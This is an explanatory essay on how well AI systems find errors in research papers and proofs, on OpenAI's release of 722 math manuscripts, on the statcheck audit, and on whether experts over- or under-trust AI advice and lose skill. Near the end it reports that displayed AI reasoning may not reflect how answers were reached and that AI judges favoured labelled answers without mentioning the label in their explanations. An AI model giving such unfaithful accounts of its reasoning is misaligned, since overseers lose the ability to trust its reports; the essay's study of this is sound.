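Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found lower rates still. He introduced 145 errors into papers submitted to ICLR, such as a changed number in the abstract or a reversed conclusion, and left the contradicting evidence in place. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when he asked only for a review, and 22.2% when he added a sentence telling them to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews by models that had seen only the text still described the figures.

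| | Models | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***To Err Is Human*** | GPT-5, with a second copy to filter | 90, from wrong citations to advanced mathematics | 60% |
| **Xi and colleagues** | GPT-5, the best of five | 713, each undermining a main claim | 39% within ten guesses |
| **Alharbi** | Two older models that anyone can download | 145 contradictions within a paper | 12%, or 22% when told to cross-check |

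We can't infer much about leading models from the last row, because Alharbi tested two that were already well behind them. The gap between the first two rows is more worrying, since both results come from GPT-5. Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, because Xi and colleagues counted only ten guesses, but part is probably due to the errors themselves. If so, a checker's overall recall will overstate how well it finds the errors that invalidate a paper, because those are harder to find than wrong citations.

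Human referees miss many errors too. In an experiment that Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008, 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* read papers with nine major errors planted in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. This shows that a checker can miss most errors and still be useful, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 is better than a referee, because these were medical papers with different kinds of error.

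AI companies have released much stronger models since these tests, and their recall is probably higher. But there is little published evidence on them. Castillo-Ramirez had only five flags to judge, and KAPPA's test covered only three papers. Xi and colleagues have released their planted errors for anyone to use, so a proper test would not be hard to arrange.

### What a flag is worth, and what silence is worth

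Precision depends partly on how common errors are, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 lemmas, so 83% precision in one test doesn't mean the next flag has an 83% chance of being right. That example didn't cover how much we can conclude when the AI finds nothing. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 published theorems, of which 5% are wrong. It catches 60% of the wrong ones, matching GPT-5's recall on the 90 planted mistakes, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Both 5% figures are invented.

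| | AI flags it | AI finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theorem wrong** | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| **Theorem right** | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Before the check, each theorem had a 5% chance of being wrong. Of the 775 flagged theorems, 300 (about 39%) are wrong, compared with 200 (about 2%) of the 9,225 that weren't flagged. A flag therefore makes an error nearly eight times as likely as it was before the check, which is a good reason to look at the proof, but the theorem is still more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who deferred to every flag would throw out 475 correct theorems along with the 300 false ones.

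Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than raising recall would. If the AI found 90% of the wrong theorems and raised as many false alarms as before, 49% of its flags would be right. If its recall stayed at 60% but it raised false alarms on only 1% of correct theorems, 76% of its flags would be right. Better recall mainly gives readers more reason to trust the theorems the AI doesn't flag. At 90% recall, an unflagged theorem would have about a 0.6% chance of being wrong.

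This helps explain the GPT-5 checker's high precision, since it was looking for mistakes of any size in papers that average several each. A false main theorem is much rarer than a mistyped formula, so a checker that is right about five flags in six overall could still be wrong about most of its claims that a main theorem is false. To judge how far to trust the checker, readers need a separate precision figure for serious errors.

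### The cost of checking every flag

At 4.66 flags per paper, 2,500 papers yield about 11,650 flags. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 1,940 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At the measured precision, about 1,960 of the flags are false, and checking those takes about 330 of the hours.

The AI costs less than 50 cents a paper, or under $1,250 for the whole set. Paying the expert $50 an hour to check its corrections would cost about $97,000, nearly 80 times as much. That estimate assumes ten minutes per correction, which is optimistic for anything but a slip in arithmetic or notation.

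Machine learning produces far more than 2,500 papers a year. Alharbi notes that ICLR received 19,814 submissions for its 2026 conference and needed about 80,000 reviews, when conferences were already struggling to recruit reviewers. At the same rate, the checker would produce about 92,000 flags for those submissions, more than one per review.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a similar problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the results, so part of the release corrected conjectures. One manuscript listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, concerns Borsuk's conjecture, which says how many pieces are enough to cut any shape into smaller ones. Mathematicians already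 knew that the conjecture fails in 64 dimensions, and the manuscript argues that it fails in nine.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost between $100 and $1,000. If each manuscript took a week to check, one specialist would need 14 years to check them all.

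According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI has promised more. A warning in the repository said that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first issue to come up. In a notice of 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the mistake before publication.

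By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which brings the total with the three withdrawals to 17 out of 722, or 2.4%. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics, and for new work on hard problems the figure is impressively low. But it includes only the errors people had found in four days, when they could have read only a small part of the release closely. OpenAI also chose which manuscripts to publish after the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 722 can't show how often it produced wrong proofs for the other problems.

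Some manuscripts are much more urgent to check because others depend on them. One manuscript argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof would settle a famous question, but it fails if either of two other new manuscripts in the release is wrong, and nobody had confirmed those by 10 October. By contrast, four manuscripts cite a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that has a complete Lean proof. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition, so an expert can quickly confirm what the computer has checked.

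The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm, partly over what such releases will do to peer review. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". That is fair, but completing the work will take a great deal of other people's time. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which would cover some of that time.

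### When a program reported on 50,000 psychology papers

Psychologists have already been through a mass audit by Statcheck, a program by the Dutch researchers Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp. It looks for statistical results in a standard format and recalculates each p-value from the other reported numbers. If a paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04", the first two numbers imply a p-value of about .07, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. An error in the p-value would change the paper's conclusion, because psychologists usually call a result significant only if p is below .05.

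Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 results from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers contained at least one inconsistent result, and about one in eight contained an inconsistency that might have changed whether a finding was significant. There was little uproar when they published this in 2015, because they described the field as a whole and did not accuse particular researchers.

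In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, posted statcheck reports on PubPeer for about 50,000 papers. PubPeer emailed many of the authors. Mathias Kauff, a German psychologist, learned that one of his papers appeared to contain several miscalculations. They turned out to be rounding errors, but he told the *Guardian* that he had felt frightened and exposed. The German Psychological Society complained that authors had no chance to respond before the reports appeared, and that a report could damage someone's reputation even if the program was wrong.

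Statcheck can misread a legitimate one-sided test, which gives half the usual p-value, or a p-value that the authors adjusted because they had run many tests. Nuijten and colleagues later found that it classified at least 96% of results correctly. That is far better than any AI checker has shown, but authors still resented the reports. Many seem to have objected less to the arithmetic than to learning about it in public from a program.

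The same tool caused much less trouble when authors could use it before publication. They could deal with a flag in a few minutes, without embarrassment. *Psychological Science* began using statcheck during peer review in 2016, and another journal followed. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts later found that reporting errors fell more steeply in these two journals than in two similar ones that had not adopted it. The journals chose whether to take part, so other reforms could explain some of the difference.

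Authors may find an AI's flags harder to accept than statcheck's. Anyone can look up the rule statcheck applies, rerun the program and get the same result. A language model doesn't follow a fixed rule like this, and the errors it flags can change from one run to the next.

### Mass audits and public trust

In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes considered what will happen when AI can audit everything scientists have published. They worried that people who want to discredit science could use the results to portray it as broken, even if most of what the audit found was routine. They attributed part of the danger to an idealised picture of scientists that ordinary research can't live up to.

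*To Err Is Human* contains figures that could become the headlines "99% of AI research papers have mistakes" and "Mistakes at NeurIPS rose by 55% in four years." Those headlines would leave out that both figures count flags, including false ones, and that most of the flags are for minor mistakes.

Experiments also support this worry. Tobias Wingen and colleagues found in 2020 that people trusted psychology less when they learned how many of its findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. Telling them the reasons for the failures or describing reforms did not clearly restore their trust, although the experiments could have missed a small effect. If scientists publish an audit and explain it afterwards, the explanation may not restore trust.

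But some loss of trust would be deserved. People who believe peer review catches nearly all mistakes trust individual papers too much, and an audit would bring their trust closer to what those papers deserve. The harm comes when they also distrust conclusions that don't depend on any one paper. Suppose four independent lines of evidence support a conclusion, and each has a one in four chance of being wrong. The chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 256. Real lines of evidence often share data or assumptions, so the true figure would be higher, but a conclusion with broad support is still much more likely to be right than any one of the papers behind it.

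Suppressing audits would be worse than publishing them. The tools are cheap enough for a hostile group to run its own audits, and it would have no reason to remove the false alarms. Scientists can better protect public trust by publishing confirmed errors and explaining what each one changes than by publishing a count of unchecked flags.

### Rationing the checking

The statcheck episode suggests that flags should go to the authors first, in private. That also solves much of the time problem, because checking all 11,650 flags would take one expert about a year, while each of the 2,500 teams of authors could check its own in about 47 minutes. Authors also know their papers better than an outsider does. Outsiders would need to check only the flags that authors rejected. If authors rejected exactly the false ones, that would leave about 1,960 flags, or 330 hours of work.

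Toda's experience with economics journals suggests that authors won't be that honest about every flag, and some authors have died or left research. An editor could set a deadline for replies and send any serious flag still unanswered to an independent referee. The long waits in the women's health cases show what can happen without a deadline.

Human checkers can also start with the flags marked serious. About 680 of the 2,500 papers had one, and an hour on each would take about a third of the time needed to check everything. They would miss some important mistakes, since the AI checker failed to mark 24 of the 86 that people considered serious. Looking at how many other results rely on a paper would therefore also help. The sign error in October, for example, would have done little harm if nothing else had used the manuscript.

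Another way to save experts' time is to make senders check their corrections before submitting them. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He reported in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports his project had received that year were genuine, and that about a fifth were AI-written junk. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. But a few months before the rewards ended, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. A rule that senders must first confirm each fault themselves would have let in Rogers's list, while a ban on AI would have kept it out along with the junk.

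In mathematics, the sender can include a Lean proof, so people need to check only the statement. Producing these proofs is becoming much easier, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported in November that AI's ability to formalise proofs is changing the field. OpenAI could reasonably have held back each manuscript until it had a Lean proof, or at least those that other manuscripts depended on. Most other fields have no equivalent, but a journal could require each reported error to come with the failing case or the two contradictory passages.

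Anyone who publishes flags in bulk could also pay independent experts to check a random sample of 100 and publish the result with the flags. At ten minutes a flag, the check would take about 17 hours. If the experts confirmed 83, readers would know that the tool's precision was probably between 75% and 90%. If someone had done this for the 872 errors in astrophysics, other astronomers would have known whether the list was worth their time.

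## Do experts trust AI too little or too much, and can they keep the skill to check it?

Paying experts to check a sample of an AI's flags works only if they judge each flag on its merits and can tell which ones are right. An expert can reject a sound correction because it came from a machine, or accept an unsound one for the same reason. Experts who rely on AI for years may also lose the skill to check it.

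### Separating the two errors

An experiment can tell these two errors apart by independently varying where a correction seems to come from and whether it is right. Suppose researchers show referees 400 corrections, half of them sound. At random, they label half of each kind as a colleague's work and the other half as an AI's. Here are some invented results for how often the referees accept them:

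| | Sound corrections | Unsound corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled as a colleague's** | 80% | 30% |
| **Labelled as an AI's** | 65% | 45% |

The AI label makes referees reject more sound corrections and accept more unsound ones. Because they accept 55% of the corrections under each label, a study that reported only the total would miss this effect. A study that used only unsound AI corrections would also mislead, because it would show that referees accept 45% of them but not that they accept 30% of a colleague's unsound corrections.

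*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes an experiment of this kind with 46 members of the public. They looked at X-rays alongside advice such as "AI: Fractured" or "Radiologists: Fractured", which was right 60% of the time.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported *algorithm aversion*: after people saw a statistical model make mistakes, they avoided it even when it was more accurate than a person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*: people relied on the same advice more when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The two findings are compatible, because people can trust an algorithm at first and stop when they see it fail. Most participants in both studies were not experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that professional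 forecasters in Logg's research relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### What experts do with AI advice

Experts seem to care whether they think advice came from an AI or an expert. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated advice without knowing who had written it. They couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice, and they rated the AI's higher for some kinds of empathy. Yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. This doesn't prove the belief caused the preference, since they may have liked a piece of advice first and then guessed that an expert wrote it.

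Saying they prefer human advice does little to protect experts from bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors may therefore follow bad AI advice mainly because they tend to follow bad advice from any source.

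Radiologists can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. Sánchez describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study doesn't show how accurate they would have been without suggestions, and few systems in clinical use are wrong 30% of the time.

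An AI that finds nothing can also mislead experts. In a 2026 study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when the readers worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The same danger applies to papers that an AI checker has passed as error-free.

Neither training nor scepticism seems to prevent experts from trusting AI too much. In a 2026 trial, 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped a little. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their own attitudes to AI.

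Experts can also trust AI too little. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have gained so little because they dismissed its correct suggestions or because they asked it the wrong questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

### When doctors improved on bad advice

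The most encouraging result comes from a larger experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

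| | Choices the experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| **Always following the AI's recommendation** | 31.8% |
| **Physicians without AI** | 47.1% |
| **Physicians shown the recommendation** | 56.3% |

Physicians who saw the recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did better than unaided physicians, though that difference could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid. These nearby choices were optimal much more often than choices further away. Some physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

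Even so, physicians were not good at recognising bad advice. Seeing a recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it exactly from 8.0% without AI to 26.8%, and this effect was not clearly weaker when the advice was poor. Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid made optimal choices just 42.9% of the time, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less directive advice to leave them freer to think.

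The AI's average performance would have misled anyone deciding whether to defer to it. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations looked better on average than what the doctors had done, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. A hospital that wants its doctors to trust the AI the right amount therefore needs to track its performance separately on difficult cases, where doctors most want help.

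### Authors who received AI reviews

Scientists seem willing to use corrections from an AI without trusting it much. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, added a clearly labelled ChatGPT review to the human reviews of papers at two computer science venues. The AI reviews played no part in deciding which papers to accept. Afterwards, 56 authors of 40 papers answered a questionnaire:

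- 84% found the AI review useful.
- 80% said it raised issues that the human reviewers had missed.
- 82% used at least some of its suggestions in their final version.
- 52% reported minor inaccuracies, and another 16% reported comments that were clearly wrong, misleading or irrelevant.

More than half trusted the AI review less than the human ones. Some of its criticisms were real but exaggerated. One author's paper got two accepts and a weak accept from human reviewers, but ChatGPT's scores averaged a weak reject, mostly for limitations already acknowledged in the paper. Another team's ChatGPT review included a question about why they hadn't used certain data, although they had explained in the paper that the data were unavailable.

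People who favour checking corrections would recommend using some comments while distrusting the source. But the questionnaire can't show whether the authors chose the right comments, because nobody independently judged which were correct. Only 35% of the invited authors responded, and most respondents at one venue were undergraduate or master's students.

A larger trial at the AI conference AAAI found a similar mix of approval and caution. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. Yet most reviewers said the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper.

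### Why displayed reasoning can persuade too easily

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user often sees those steps or a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to defer for bad reasons:

1. Text such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resembles a person thinking, so readers treat the system as something capable of judgment.
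2. That is not enough to make them defer, since few people would let just anyone calculate a drug dose. They defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do.
3. The displayed steps seem to support that belief. But they may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so they are poor evidence that the answer is sound.

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference, but they cite some suggestive research. In one study, when an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice about skin conditions, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

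They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking AI to give reasons for its answers. That seems too strong for corrections that a reader can test directly, such as a counterexample to a theorem. A doctor often can't test a fluent argument for a diagnosis that way. The warning is most useful where readers can judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds. In those cases, an AI should point to evidence the reader can inspect, such as a shadow on a scan, and leave out its reasoning.

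### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI on some days to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

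Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 11. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years' practice. With AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, still below the rate before AI.

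The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. The patients were slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

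A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted patients with a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
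|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Given sampling error, the experienced doctors' true rate after the AI was removed could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A loss as large as the Polish one would have lowered it to about 21%, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it can't exclude a smaller one. The comparison is also rough because the two studies counted different growths and used different AI systems.

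Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the computer to highlight growths might look less carefully on days when it is off, and recover once the hospital stops using AI. But the habit would still harm patients until then.

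A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' detection without AI, over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study was done at a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI. Doctors can also improve with three years of practice, which might have hidden some loss of skill.

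A better test would randomly assign some doctors to start using AI now and others to start a year later, then compare how well the two groups perform colonoscopies without AI. None of these studies did that. They also involved only doctors who had trained without AI, so they can't show whether a doctor who has always had AI would develop the skill at all.

### Why the loss would be hard to notice

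A community that can no longer check corrections has to defer to their source. The argument for preemption may justify deferring to the AI when it is more reliable than the community, but someone has to establish that it is, and do so again as the AI and the questions change.

Suppose an AI flags 100 errors, and an expert checks each flag to measure the AI's precision. A skilled expert confirms 95% of the real errors and 5% of the false alarms. An expert who has lost the skill, and mostly agrees with the AI, confirms 95% of the real errors and 75% of the false alarms. With these invented figures, the experts would report the following:

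| | Flags that are real errors | Skilled expert confirms | Expert without the skill confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A good AI** | 80 | 77 | 91 |
| **A worse AI** | 60 | 59 | 87 |

As the expert gets worse at checking, the AI appears to get better. If a new version of the AI then raises twice as many false alarms, the skilled expert sees its precision fall by 18 points, while the expert who has lost skill sees it fall by only 4 points. Everyone involved might think their trust was well calibrated, because they had measured the AI's precision and found it was high.

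Measurements that don't depend on the expert's judgment avoid this problem. Lean can check a proof no matter how little mathematics the user remembers. In medicine, a laboratory can examine a growth that a doctor has removed. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out that physicians often never learn whether their diagnoses were right. Historians and judges usually get even less evidence of whether they were right.

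### Can one AI check another?

If people lose the ability to check AI, a second AI could do it for them. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each finds 60% of the errors in a set of papers, as GPT-5 did with the planted mistakes, and so misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 40% together, and the second AI adds nothing. For every 100 errors:

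| | Unrelated misses | Halfway between | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both find the error** | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| **Only one finds it** | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| **Both miss it** | 16 | 28 | 40 |

Two models can miss the same mistake because they learned from similar text or because some mistakes are hard for any checker to find. Twelve rounds of AI checking passed a draft on the Manin constant conjecture that contained a mistake. If each round had had an independent 60% chance of finding it, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 60,000 tries. The mistake was far more likely to have been hard for all the checkers, even though they included different companies' models.

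*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI peer reviews also resemble one another, an effect it calls a "hivemind". It tested how well review scores predicted which papers the ICLR conference would accept. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. With the two scores combined, the accepted paper ranked higher 88% of the time. This suggests that people and AI notice different things, although the decision-makers had read the reviews, so the scores may have influenced the decisions they were used to predict.

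AI checkers can be biased too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which AI checkers rated AI-written papers above human-written ones. In another study, AI judges preferred answers labelled as a human's or an expert's, but didn't mention the label when they explained their choice. So it makes sense to hide the labels from AI checkers as well as from people.

A second AI adds false alarms too. In the earlier example of 10,000 theorems, one AI found 300 of the 500 wrong ones and falsely flagged 475. If a second AI is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the pair finds 420 of the wrong theorems, but false alarms rise to about 926. The share of flags that are right falls from 39% to 31%, which leaves more work for people. Keeping only the flags that both AIs raise would reduce false alarms, but it would also discard some real errors.

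A second AI is therefore worth having when tests show that it catches errors the first one misses. Anyone can test this by giving both AIs the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. Using a model from another company may help, but the number of shared misses is much better evidence than who made the model. A human checker will often add more than a third AI would, provided the human reads the paper before seeing what the AIs said.

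### Blind trials, planted errors and unaided work

In Scientific American, Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Several safeguards are promising but unproven.

A journal could hide the source of a correction until its referees had judged it. This would take little effort and would stop referees from rejecting a sound correction because an AI made it, but it wouldn't make them any better at spotting an unsound one. Hiding the source also hides its track record, which is useful when referees have only weak ways to check the correction. The editor could therefore reveal the source after the referees had written down their first judgment.

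Planted errors test whether people are still paying attention. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A hospital could likewise add wrong AI suggestions to old cases that no longer affect a patient's care. If its doctors rejected 40 of 50 planted suggestions, their true rejection rate would probably be between two-thirds and nine-tenths. Choosing how many to plant is difficult. Doctors may learn to distrust a good system if 30% of the suggestions they see are wrong, as in the mammogram study, but if only 1% are planted, a hospital needs 5,000 suggestions to get 50 tests.

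Sánchez proposes measuring how often doctors override the AI, and planted errors would also help interpret that rate. A rate near zero might mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If the same doctors catch most of the planted errors, the first explanation is much more likely.

Sánchez also suggests regularly testing how well doctors work without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. It could therefore test a whole department but rarely a single doctor. AI-free days may also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about eight percentage points. On that estimate, 100 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about eight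 more patients than 100 with it. The harm may be smaller, because some doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual when working without AI.

For scans, papers and legal transcripts, experts can avoid losing their skill by working alone before they consult the AI. A radiologist could record her own reading before the software shows its suggestion, and a referee could finish a report before opening the AI's. They would spend more time on each case but keep practising, and every disagreement would be on record for someone to settle later. This is harder in colonoscopy, because a second look keeps the patient on the table for longer.
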